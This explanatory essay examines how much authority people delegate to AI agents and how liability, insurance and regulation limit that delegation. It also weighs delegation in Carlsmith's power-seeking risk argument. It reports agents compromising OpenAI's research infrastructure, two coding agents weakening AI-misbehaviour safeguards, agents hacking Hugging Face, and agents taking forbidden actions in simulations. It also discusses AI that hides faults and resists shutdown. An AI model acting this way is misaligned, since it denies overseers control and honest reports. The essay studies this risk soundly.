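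An agent with a 46% success rate is still far from able to run a project. If a project had five such tasks in a row, and success at each were independent of the others, agents would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because an agent that understands a project will tend to do well on most of its tasks. But a person would still have to stay closely involved in most projects.

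OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) supports this. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

According to the same report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. This figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes it as more than three days of research output.

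### Reliance without much authority

People can come to depend on agents before giving them much authority. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. This is a small loss of fallback capacity, and it is easy to reverse as long as the people who gave the advice still work there.

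OpenAI also had to take work back from its agents. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that they had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. So people could still intervene, and the company could withstand the interruption. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, but researchers moved much of their computing to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Restricting one model may therefore do little to reduce how much work people delegate to AI overall.

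More worryingly, according to an incident report OpenAI published in October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Although agents were limited in what they could decide, these two could evidently affect the systems that were supposed to catch them.

### How users supervise agents

Anthropic reported in February 2026 on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking every action to watching the agent and stepping in.

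This is a move from "acts after approval" towards "acts unless vetoed" on the scale of delegation depth. It could even improve oversight where users had been approving actions without reviewing them, but only if the user notices a harmful action in time to stop it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

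Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering made up nearly half of their activity. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These proportions are reassuring, but the 0.8% figure weighs all irreversible actions equally, so sending an email to a customer counts as much as opening the wrong circuit breaker would.

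### Capacity is growing faster than the number of users

Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents, which limits how many could be at work, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, capacity would more than double in six months, but the share of US employees using AI daily rose by less than a quarter between February and August 2026. The two measures cover different places and slightly different periods, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

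Some of the new capacity may be idle, some serves consumers, and some goes to people who already used AI and now use much more of it. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, though part of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models. A survey that asks whether people use AI would show no change. A few organisations could therefore delegate much more work to AI while the national figures barely changed.

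### The lag between buying motors and redesigning factories

Large investment with little effect on profits has happened before. In 1990 the economist Paul David used the history of electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the same history.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected every machine to the shaft. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used one to turn the same shaft. This saved some fuel, but the factory still had to keep its machines along the shaft and run the whole shaft even if only one machine was in use. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.

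That meant building a new factory, and few owners would abandon an old one that still made money. Public power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half about 20 years later, and productivity surged in the 1920s.

Many firms seem to have adopted AI without changing how they work, much as early factories used electric motors to turn their old drive shafts. An agent that drafts a contract in two minutes saves little time if the draft waits a week for three managers to sign it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the companies getting the most value from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The first group had only 92 respondents, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganise, but the pattern fits David's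 account. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also fits that account, because it finds the benefits concentrated in individual tasks.

Managers also tend to expect faster change than they get. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI at all, though. TechInformed reports that in late 2025, just over 20% of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

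Agents might still spread much faster than motors did, because they need no new buildings and can often work through software a firm already has. Unlike motors, they can also help to design and build whatever is missing. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could make it themselves with coding agents.

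The lag is only partly reassuring, because firms will remove human checks if the biggest gains come from redesigning work so that it can proceed without waiting for people. A company that has only added AI agents to an existing process can switch them off and carry on more slowly, but after a redesign it may have no old process to return to. Profits and deep dependence on AI could therefore arrive together, after years in which neither was apparent.

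### The missing figures

On current evidence, people delegate the most to AI in software development. Delegation elsewhere is mostly limited, with narrow exceptions such as driverless taxis and the AI that declines card payments. Even in software, people can usually still reject the AI's work.

That conclusion is weakest for the functions that matter most, because no public series tracks how much authority AI has over them. McKinsey reports on agents in energy companies, but it sorts them into general categories such as human resources and IT, with none for dispatching electricity. The Census Bureau counts firms, so its figures would barely change if a control room switched to AI. Armed forces keep most of their figures secret.

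Measuring AI's authority would require asking each operator what the most consequential action is that AI can take without approval, how often people overrule it, and which other operators use the same model. The full answers might be too useful to attackers to publish, but industry-wide totals would be less sensitive. Measuring fallback capacity requires drills as well as a questionnaire. The drills need to record how long staff take to assume control while people with manual experience still work there, so that there is a baseline for measuring how much slower their successors are.

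## Whether liability, insurance and regulation will hold delegation back

Even a very capable AI could be given no authority over a power grid if doing so were illegal or too expensive. If an AI system blacked out a city, courts could make the grid operator or the system's maker pay, so both have a reason to be careful. The operator's insurer could charge more for a control room without engineers, or refuse to cover it. A regulator could require the operator to keep its engineers whatever they cost.

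As of December 2026, liability, insurance and regulation are fairly effective at limiting delegation to driverless taxis. They are much less effective at limiting delegation to AI in armed forces and in AI research inside AI companies.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* opens with a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

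Liability is harder to establish when an AI agent harms a stranger. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the driver's employer usually has to pay. But this rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and software currently has no legal duties to breach. The victim would probably have to show that the company itself was careless, which is difficult for an outsider. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but according to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation*, it doesn't make them liable without fault.

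The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. But few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide damages between a developer and the company that deployed its system.

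Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle this, but none had become law by early December 2026. The table draws on the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

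| Proposal | Effect on liability |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | People could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. A deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Developers and operators of AI agents would be criminally and civilly liable for hacking. |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Third parties could sue developers more easily. |
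| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. |

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to covering misalignment. But most of these proposals focus on developers, while the grid operator or bank decides how much to delegate. Another federal draft, on safety rules, leaves most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). An operator that expects the developer to pay for any damage has less reason to keep its engineers. The developer could raise its price or forbid risky uses in its contracts, but it knows much less than the operator about what happens in the control room.

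Developer liability has also been hard to pass into law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that included it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that three later state bills moved away from liability and focused on transparency.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defective dispatch system cut off the heating and people froze to death, their families could claim against its maker. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a shop that only lost a week's sales could not claim.

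A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue companies that use AI carelessly as well as those that make it. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a careless grid operator still depend mainly on each country's ordinary law.

### Waymo's freeways

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

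So a state can take authority back from a machine before anyone gets hurt, but the conditions here were favourable. Police officers saw the cars drive badly, and the state had the power to restrict them. Passengers could still get where they were going, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give over half a million rides a week. Withdrawing them from the freeways disrupted the public very little, whereas switching off a grid's only dispatch system would be far more disruptive.

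Waymo also illustrates how liability can favour machines. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Suppose a taxi company with human drivers pays $100 million a year for injury crashes. At the same cost per crash, it would pay $18 million if driverless cars covered the same miles. Even if juries awarded five times as much against a machine, it would pay $90 million. Once a machine is this much safer, liability gives companies a reason to delegate, and a company that kept its human drivers might eventually have to justify that in court.

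That result is good for road safety but could be bad in a control room, where an AI system might cut the operator's yearly bill for ordinary outages while adding a small risk of a national one. Waymo's 270 million miles provide strong evidence about common crashes, but very little about a software fault that might affect every car on the same day.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability deters a company less when the possible harm is larger than everything the company owns. Suppose a grid operator worth $10 billion could save $50 million a year by replacing its engineers with AI, and that this would add a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a blackout costing society $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, 20 times the saving. But the operator can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and replacing the engineers is profitable. The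 legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

Courts have sometimes limited companies' liability further. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. Courts had found the electricity company, Con Edison, grossly negligent in causing the blackout, but in 1985 the state's highest court ruled that the tenant couldn't recover damages from it because his landlord had the contract for electricity in the shared areas. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability manageable. A city can't easily let its electricity supplier go bankrupt, but such limits make liability weakest for some of the companies whose failures would do the most harm.

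In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The added damages would reflect the larger risk, so developers would pay in advance for disasters too large to compensate afterwards. This could work for systems that fail visibly and fairly often. It would do little about an influence-seeking system that behaved well until people could no longer replace it, because courts would have no earlier cases to hear.

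### What insurers exclude

Insurers can handle many separate losses more easily than one shared loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million, so it can set a sensible price. If the companies all use the same AI model and their whole risk comes from one shared flaw, the average payout is the same, but about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion.

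Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could pay for a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not for a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including cover for company directors. The Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Other insurers see a business opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed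 by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

An insurance exclusion discourages delegation only if an organization is unwilling to bear the risk itself. A small hospital might be unwilling, but a very large company may be able to pay for its own losses, and governments often don't buy insurance at all.

Governments can also take over a risk that private insurers refuse. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident, so Congress limited the industry's liability in 1957, and companies went on to build reactors. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share the losses. A government that considered automated infrastructure essential to competing with China might do the same for AI. Taxpayers would then bear the risk, and operators would have less reason to limit it.

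### Human oversight, on paper and in practice

The European Union's AI Act is the most important law requiring human oversight of AI. The uses it classes as high-risk include safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign the job of overseeing them to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

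These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates.

| High-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
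| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly gave Brussels more time. A system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives operators a reason to install systems early.

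The Act may also not cover the most extensive delegation, where an AI runs the infrastructure itself. Its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", such as water-pressure monitors. An AI that ran a grid control room would be necessary for the grid to function, so its operator could argue that it is exempt. A court might still include it, because the Act's definition covers components whose failure endangers people.

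Older rules may limit delegation more in this case. North American reliability standards require grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with certified human operators, so a company could not legally empty its control room unless those standards changed.

But a certified operator and a stop button don't guarantee working oversight, because an inspector could find both in a control room where orders go out too fast for the engineer to examine. The AI Act requires overseers to be able to resist automation bias, but it doesn't require the operator to show in drills that its staff could run the grid without the system.

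Liability can even encourage companies to keep human oversight that is only nominal. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers inadequately. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. A company that can shift the blame this way has a reason to keep a human supervisor, but less reason to check whether that person can still do the job.

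### Armed forces and AI companies

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those that private companies supply. American liability law also protects military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for design defects in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It is uncertain how this would apply to an AI model, since nobody can write precise specifications for most of what a model does.

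New legislation might leave the same gap. A July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", though she has since revised the bill. Armed forces have their own rules on human approval, but officers can satisfy them with a cursory check.

The law covers some of the danger inside AI companies. The AI Act doesn't list AI research as a high-risk use, and it exempts much research and testing before a product goes on sale. But it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks from developing them. California requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This doesn't limit what the companies delegate.

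Liability can apply when internal agents harm outsiders. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face would at least know whom to sue. But if a misaligned agent corrupted its successor's training, nobody could sue, because nobody outside the company would have been harmed yet.

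Regulators would have to learn of the danger and act before the harm occurs. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that state laws count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, but a federal draft does not.

The more ambitious SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. The government could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. They compare the draft with two rival bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, but by then the company might already have been using the model internally for months. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

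Even the SAFE AI Act might come too late to hold delegation back. The draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Leading AI companies expect to finish handing AI research over to AI in 2027 or 2028.

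## Whether the premise is a forecast, a conditional or a hidden assumption

When AI companies say they expect to finish handing over AI research to AI in 2027 or 2028, they are making a forecast that can be checked by 2029. Most statements of the delegation premise are harder to check because they could be read as a forecast, a conditional or a hidden assumption.

As a forecast, the premise is that delegation will reach a certain depth, in a certain function, by a certain date. For example, someone might predict that by 2035 at least one national grid operator will let AI dispatch electricity and will have no staff who could take over within a day.

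As a conditional, the premise is only about what would follow if people delegated that much to AI. For example, if a grid operator did so and the AI were misaligned, a blackout might last for weeks. The conditional can be true even if no operator ever delegates that much.

The premise becomes a hidden assumption when someone defines "too much delegation" by its consequences. If the term means delegating so much that society could not recover from a failure, then a failure is catastrophic almost by definition. Nearly all of the argument then depends on whether people will ever delegate that much, even if most of the discussion is about misalignment.

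Writers on gradual risk move between these readings. Kulveit and colleagues mostly make conditional claims about what happens if AI replaces human labour, but they also list incentives that support a forecast that it will. In Christiano's account of sudden failure, the danger begins once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. He explains how society might reach that stage, but a reader who accepts that it has been reached has already accepted most of his conclusion. Anyone who starts from the deepest level of delegation, at which nobody could take over from the AI, likewise risks assuming what they should be showing.

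### How the definition moves the weight

The definition matters when estimating the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.3 chance that the leading AI systems are seriously misaligned. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.3 times the chance that people delegate enough, times the chance that catastrophe follows if both happen.

| What counts as delegation | Misaligned | People delegate this much | Catastrophe follows | Total |
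|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: AI acts without approval in a critical function | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Deep: it does so and nobody could take over quickly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Irrecoverable: society could not recover if the AI failed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.027 |

The totals match because all three rows describe the same possible futures. Mild delegation includes every case of deep delegation, and in this example catastrophes happen only in the irrecoverable cases. Delegation is nearly certain under the mild definition, so someone making the argument must show that it would lead to disaster, whereas under the irrecoverable definition delegation would almost certainly lead to disaster, and they must show that people would delegate that much.

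Evidence that settles one row can be almost useless for another. A survey proving that mild delegation had already happened would raise the probability of that delegation from 0.9 to 1, but would raise the total only from 0.027 to 0.03.

The serious mistake is to change the definition of delegation halfway through the calculation. Someone might cite the rapid spread of AI as proof that delegation is 90% likely, then describe a country with no engineers left and conclude that catastrophe would follow 45% of the time. That gives 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.12, which is four and a half times too high. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by arguing that deep delegation is unlikely and that most AI failures are easy to repair. That gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.006, which is four and a half times too low.

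### Delegation in Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released by Carlsmith in 2021, is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to an argument of this kind. It concerns agents that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline. The table also gives estimates that a group of experienced forecasters made in 2023.

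| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Forecasters, 2023 | What it assumes about delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | Nothing |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | People want to use them |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | People will deploy agents that seem good enough |
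| Some deployed agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | The agents have, or can get, the means to do it |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | People cannot take the power back |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Nothing |

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned that the figures were unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

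Carlsmith's argument has no separate premise about delegation. The closest seems to be the incentives premise. His 20% doubt about that premise is mainly about whether planning agents will be useful, since collections of specialised systems might do the same work. It has little to do with how much authority a bank or an army would give such agents. He treats deployment as the point at which a system moves from the laboratory to a position of real-world influence, and notes that this may be a series of decisions to give it a little more influence. Under this definition, a system with a small role and one that runs a power grid would both count as deployed.

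The depth of delegation therefore matters mainly to the damage and disempowerment premises. Carlsmith observes that a misaligned system could control automated factories, weapons and electrical grids more easily than ones that need human workers, and that the amount of money it could get would depend partly on its starting position. He also calls the human position "tenuous" in a world where nearly all the most capable agents seek power in unintended ways and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. That claim is conditional on very deep delegation, and he gives no separate probability that people would delegate so much.

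Readers can't infer the probability of the delegation premise from Carlsmith's list. His total also excludes catastrophes caused by misalignment without power-seeking, such as most proxy drift and accidents. A slow loss of influence that kept everyone prosperous might not meet his damage premise either, because it might never cause $1 trillion of visible harm.

Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, divides the argument differently, and delegation is even harder to find. One premise is that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and another is that incentives and coordination failures mean people will build such AI if they can. But how capable the AI must be depends on how much people have already delegated to AI. It would need enormous ability to disempower humanity from an isolated computer, and less if it already worked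 inside thousands of companies and ministries. If "capable" means capable from that second position, the premise already contains a forecast about delegation.

### What reviewers and forecasters disputed

Twelve people published reviews of Carlsmith's argument and gave probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). Their estimates of the chance that serious damage would grow into permanent disempowerment ranged from well under 1% to 95%.

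Two of the more optimistic reviewers doubted different premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 65% to trillion-dollar damage and 20% to its growing into disempowerment, while an anonymous software engineer gave 10% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives fairly close results, 13% and 9%, but Aschenbrenner expected people to recover from large failures and the engineer expected warnings to prevent them. A government that believed Aschenbrenner would worry less about preventing every failure than one that believed the engineer.

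Another reviewer, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would voluntarily give AI systems power. This is the delegation premise, and it should have been stated separately.

The forecasters in the table were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, recruited by the company Good Judgment. Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would develop dangerous agents. Their figures for the three premises up to and including alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their figures for the remaining three premises multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

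Most of that gap concerns what happens after deployment, where the depth of delegation matters, but part of it is about values. The forecasters gave only a 40% probability to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that a philosophical question, on which he has less reason to defer to them. Without that claim, their estimate of the chance of disempowerment is about 0.5% and his is about 5%, still a tenfold difference.

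Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat, because the forecasters' written arguments had mostly not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about events decades away. He had also allowed already for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. This is a reasonable response to the forecasters' numbers alone, but it doesn't answer their doubts about damage and recovery.

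Multiplying many premises can also mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, or may avoid giving any premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises pushes the answer down. The forecasters' median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. This fivefold gap doesn't prove a mistake, since medians don't have to multiply to the overall estimate, but it is a good reason not to rely on either figure. Soares also objected that survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to his earlier numbers.

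### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad's main objection is to the step from seeking power to disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

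Carlsmith's argument requires agents that want power strongly enough to override everything else they value. Someone can accept that money would help him achieve many of his goals and still not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Ordinary misalignment doesn't establish that an agent wants power that strongly. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to overthrow a government.

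Mathematical results on power-seeking don't close the gap either, in his view. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simple environments, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and shutting down is best in only six of them. If designers picked rewards at random, the agent would usually resist being switched off.

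Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. He also thinks the counting proves too much. In his example, a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. An agent in Dreamland can only count sheep and can never leave. The same kind of counting then favours Dreamland in ten cases out of 13. Either developers have a very easy way to make agents harmless, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a real agent will do. Developers also don't pick rewards blindly.

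This is a strong objection to treating extreme power-seeking as the default. His evidence that AI will be more sensible is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. But a model's answer in a chat is limited evidence about what it would do with real authority, and in simulated crises some agents have taken catastrophic actions that a superior had forbidden. Carlsmith's argument also requires only that some deployed systems seek power dangerously, so a rare motive could still matter among millions of copies.

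Delegation changes how much Thorstad's objection matters. Someone who would never rob a bank might keep quiet about money the bank paid them by mistake. Similarly, an AI system's desire for power might be too weak for it to seize a grid but strong enough for it to hide a fault that would lead people to take the grid away. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of his paper, describes a "wise fool problem" in which arguments for catastrophe from power-seeking need AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why it shouldn't. If people have already handed over the controls, the AI doesn't need to be so clever, and a dispatch system can fail in a severe winter without any desire for power.

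Delegation can therefore replace some of the power-seeking in the argument, but probably not the misalignment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, agrees that people could lose power without AI openly seeking it, but says this would still depend on misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues would disagree, because they think institutions could stop serving people even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

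### Showing that a loss would be permanent

Even a correct forecast of deep delegation would not show that people had permanently lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each further step towards that outcome needs its own evidence. They also distinguish how much influence people have now from their chance of regaining it. People under a military government, for example, may have almost no influence this year and hold free elections ten years later. Neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a given date proves that recovery is impossible. Defining delegation as irrecoverable ignores these distinctions and treats a prediction as a description of the present.

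Their way of adding up the risk avoids another common omission. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and *Q* the chance that, if it happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The total existential risk is

P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without *C*)

Slow disempowerment belongs to the part after the plus sign, since it may involve no disaster. Anyone who estimates only the chances of a disaster and of recovery from it in effect sets the risk of slow disempowerment to zero.

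### Trust depends on how systems behave

The example with three probabilities used the same chance of delegation whether or not the systems were misaligned. This is an important omission, because people choose what to delegate partly by watching how systems behave.

Visible misalignment should discourage people from delegating to AI, which can make the danger much smaller. Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Similarly, few people would buy a household robot if such robots kept killing cats. Jedlička expects some people to resist delegation even before anything goes wrong.

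It can also increase the danger. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees smarter than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about people, but they can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. During a pandemic there would be strong pressure to use them, and each success would be a reason to give them more work. But these successes wouldn't show how the chimpanzees would behave once they had a chance to take power.

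Suppose the overall chance of deep delegation stays at 0.2, the chance of misalignment at 0.3, and the chance that catastrophe follows from both at 0.45. The chance of catastrophe still depends heavily on which systems people trust.

| | Faults show early | Faults make no difference | Faults look like success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deep delegation if systems are misaligned | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
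| Chance of deep delegation if they are aligned | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

These numbers are also invented, but the eightfold range comes entirely from the link between trust and misalignment. Even with a perfect forecast of how much people will delegate, we would not know which column describes the real world. A dispatch system that hides its power cuts belongs in the last column, because its record looks better than an honest system's.

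The world could also move from one column to another. Early systems are clumsy, so people catch their faults and delegate less. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so visible failures could become rarer even if alignment had not improved. Training can have the same effect, since developers who penalise a model whenever they catch it lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. People might then delegate more because they saw fewer failures, even though that had become less reliable evidence that delegating was safe.

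Trust can also make a failure harder to recover from, since an operator that has relied on a system for years may have let its manual crew go. But one frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. Carlsmith notes that countries have held back from human cloning and that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power. Such responses are plausible while people can see what went wrong and still have an alternative.

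### What a conditional is good for

A conditional claim about delegation can be useful even if nobody can say how much people will delegate. Engineers work out what an earthquake would do to a hospital without predicting when one will happen, and the result shows them which walls to strengthen. Similarly, working out what would follow from a given level of delegation can identify what to prevent, such as a control room with no trained staff or forty operators whose backups all run the same model.

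A conditional estimate is most useful to the people who decide whether the condition comes true. In the original example, an outside observer would put the chance of catastrophe at 2.7%, because deep delegation has only a 0.2 chance of happening. A government deciding whether to allow deep delegation should leave that factor out, since its own decision will settle the matter. If it allows deep delegation, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.45, or 13.5%.

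A forecast is also a weak guide to policy because people can act on it and change the outcome. If a prediction of unstaffed control rooms led regulators to require human crews, the prediction would have been useful even though it turned out wrong. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will keep control is partly a prescription, and it could turn out wrong if people relied on it and did nothing.

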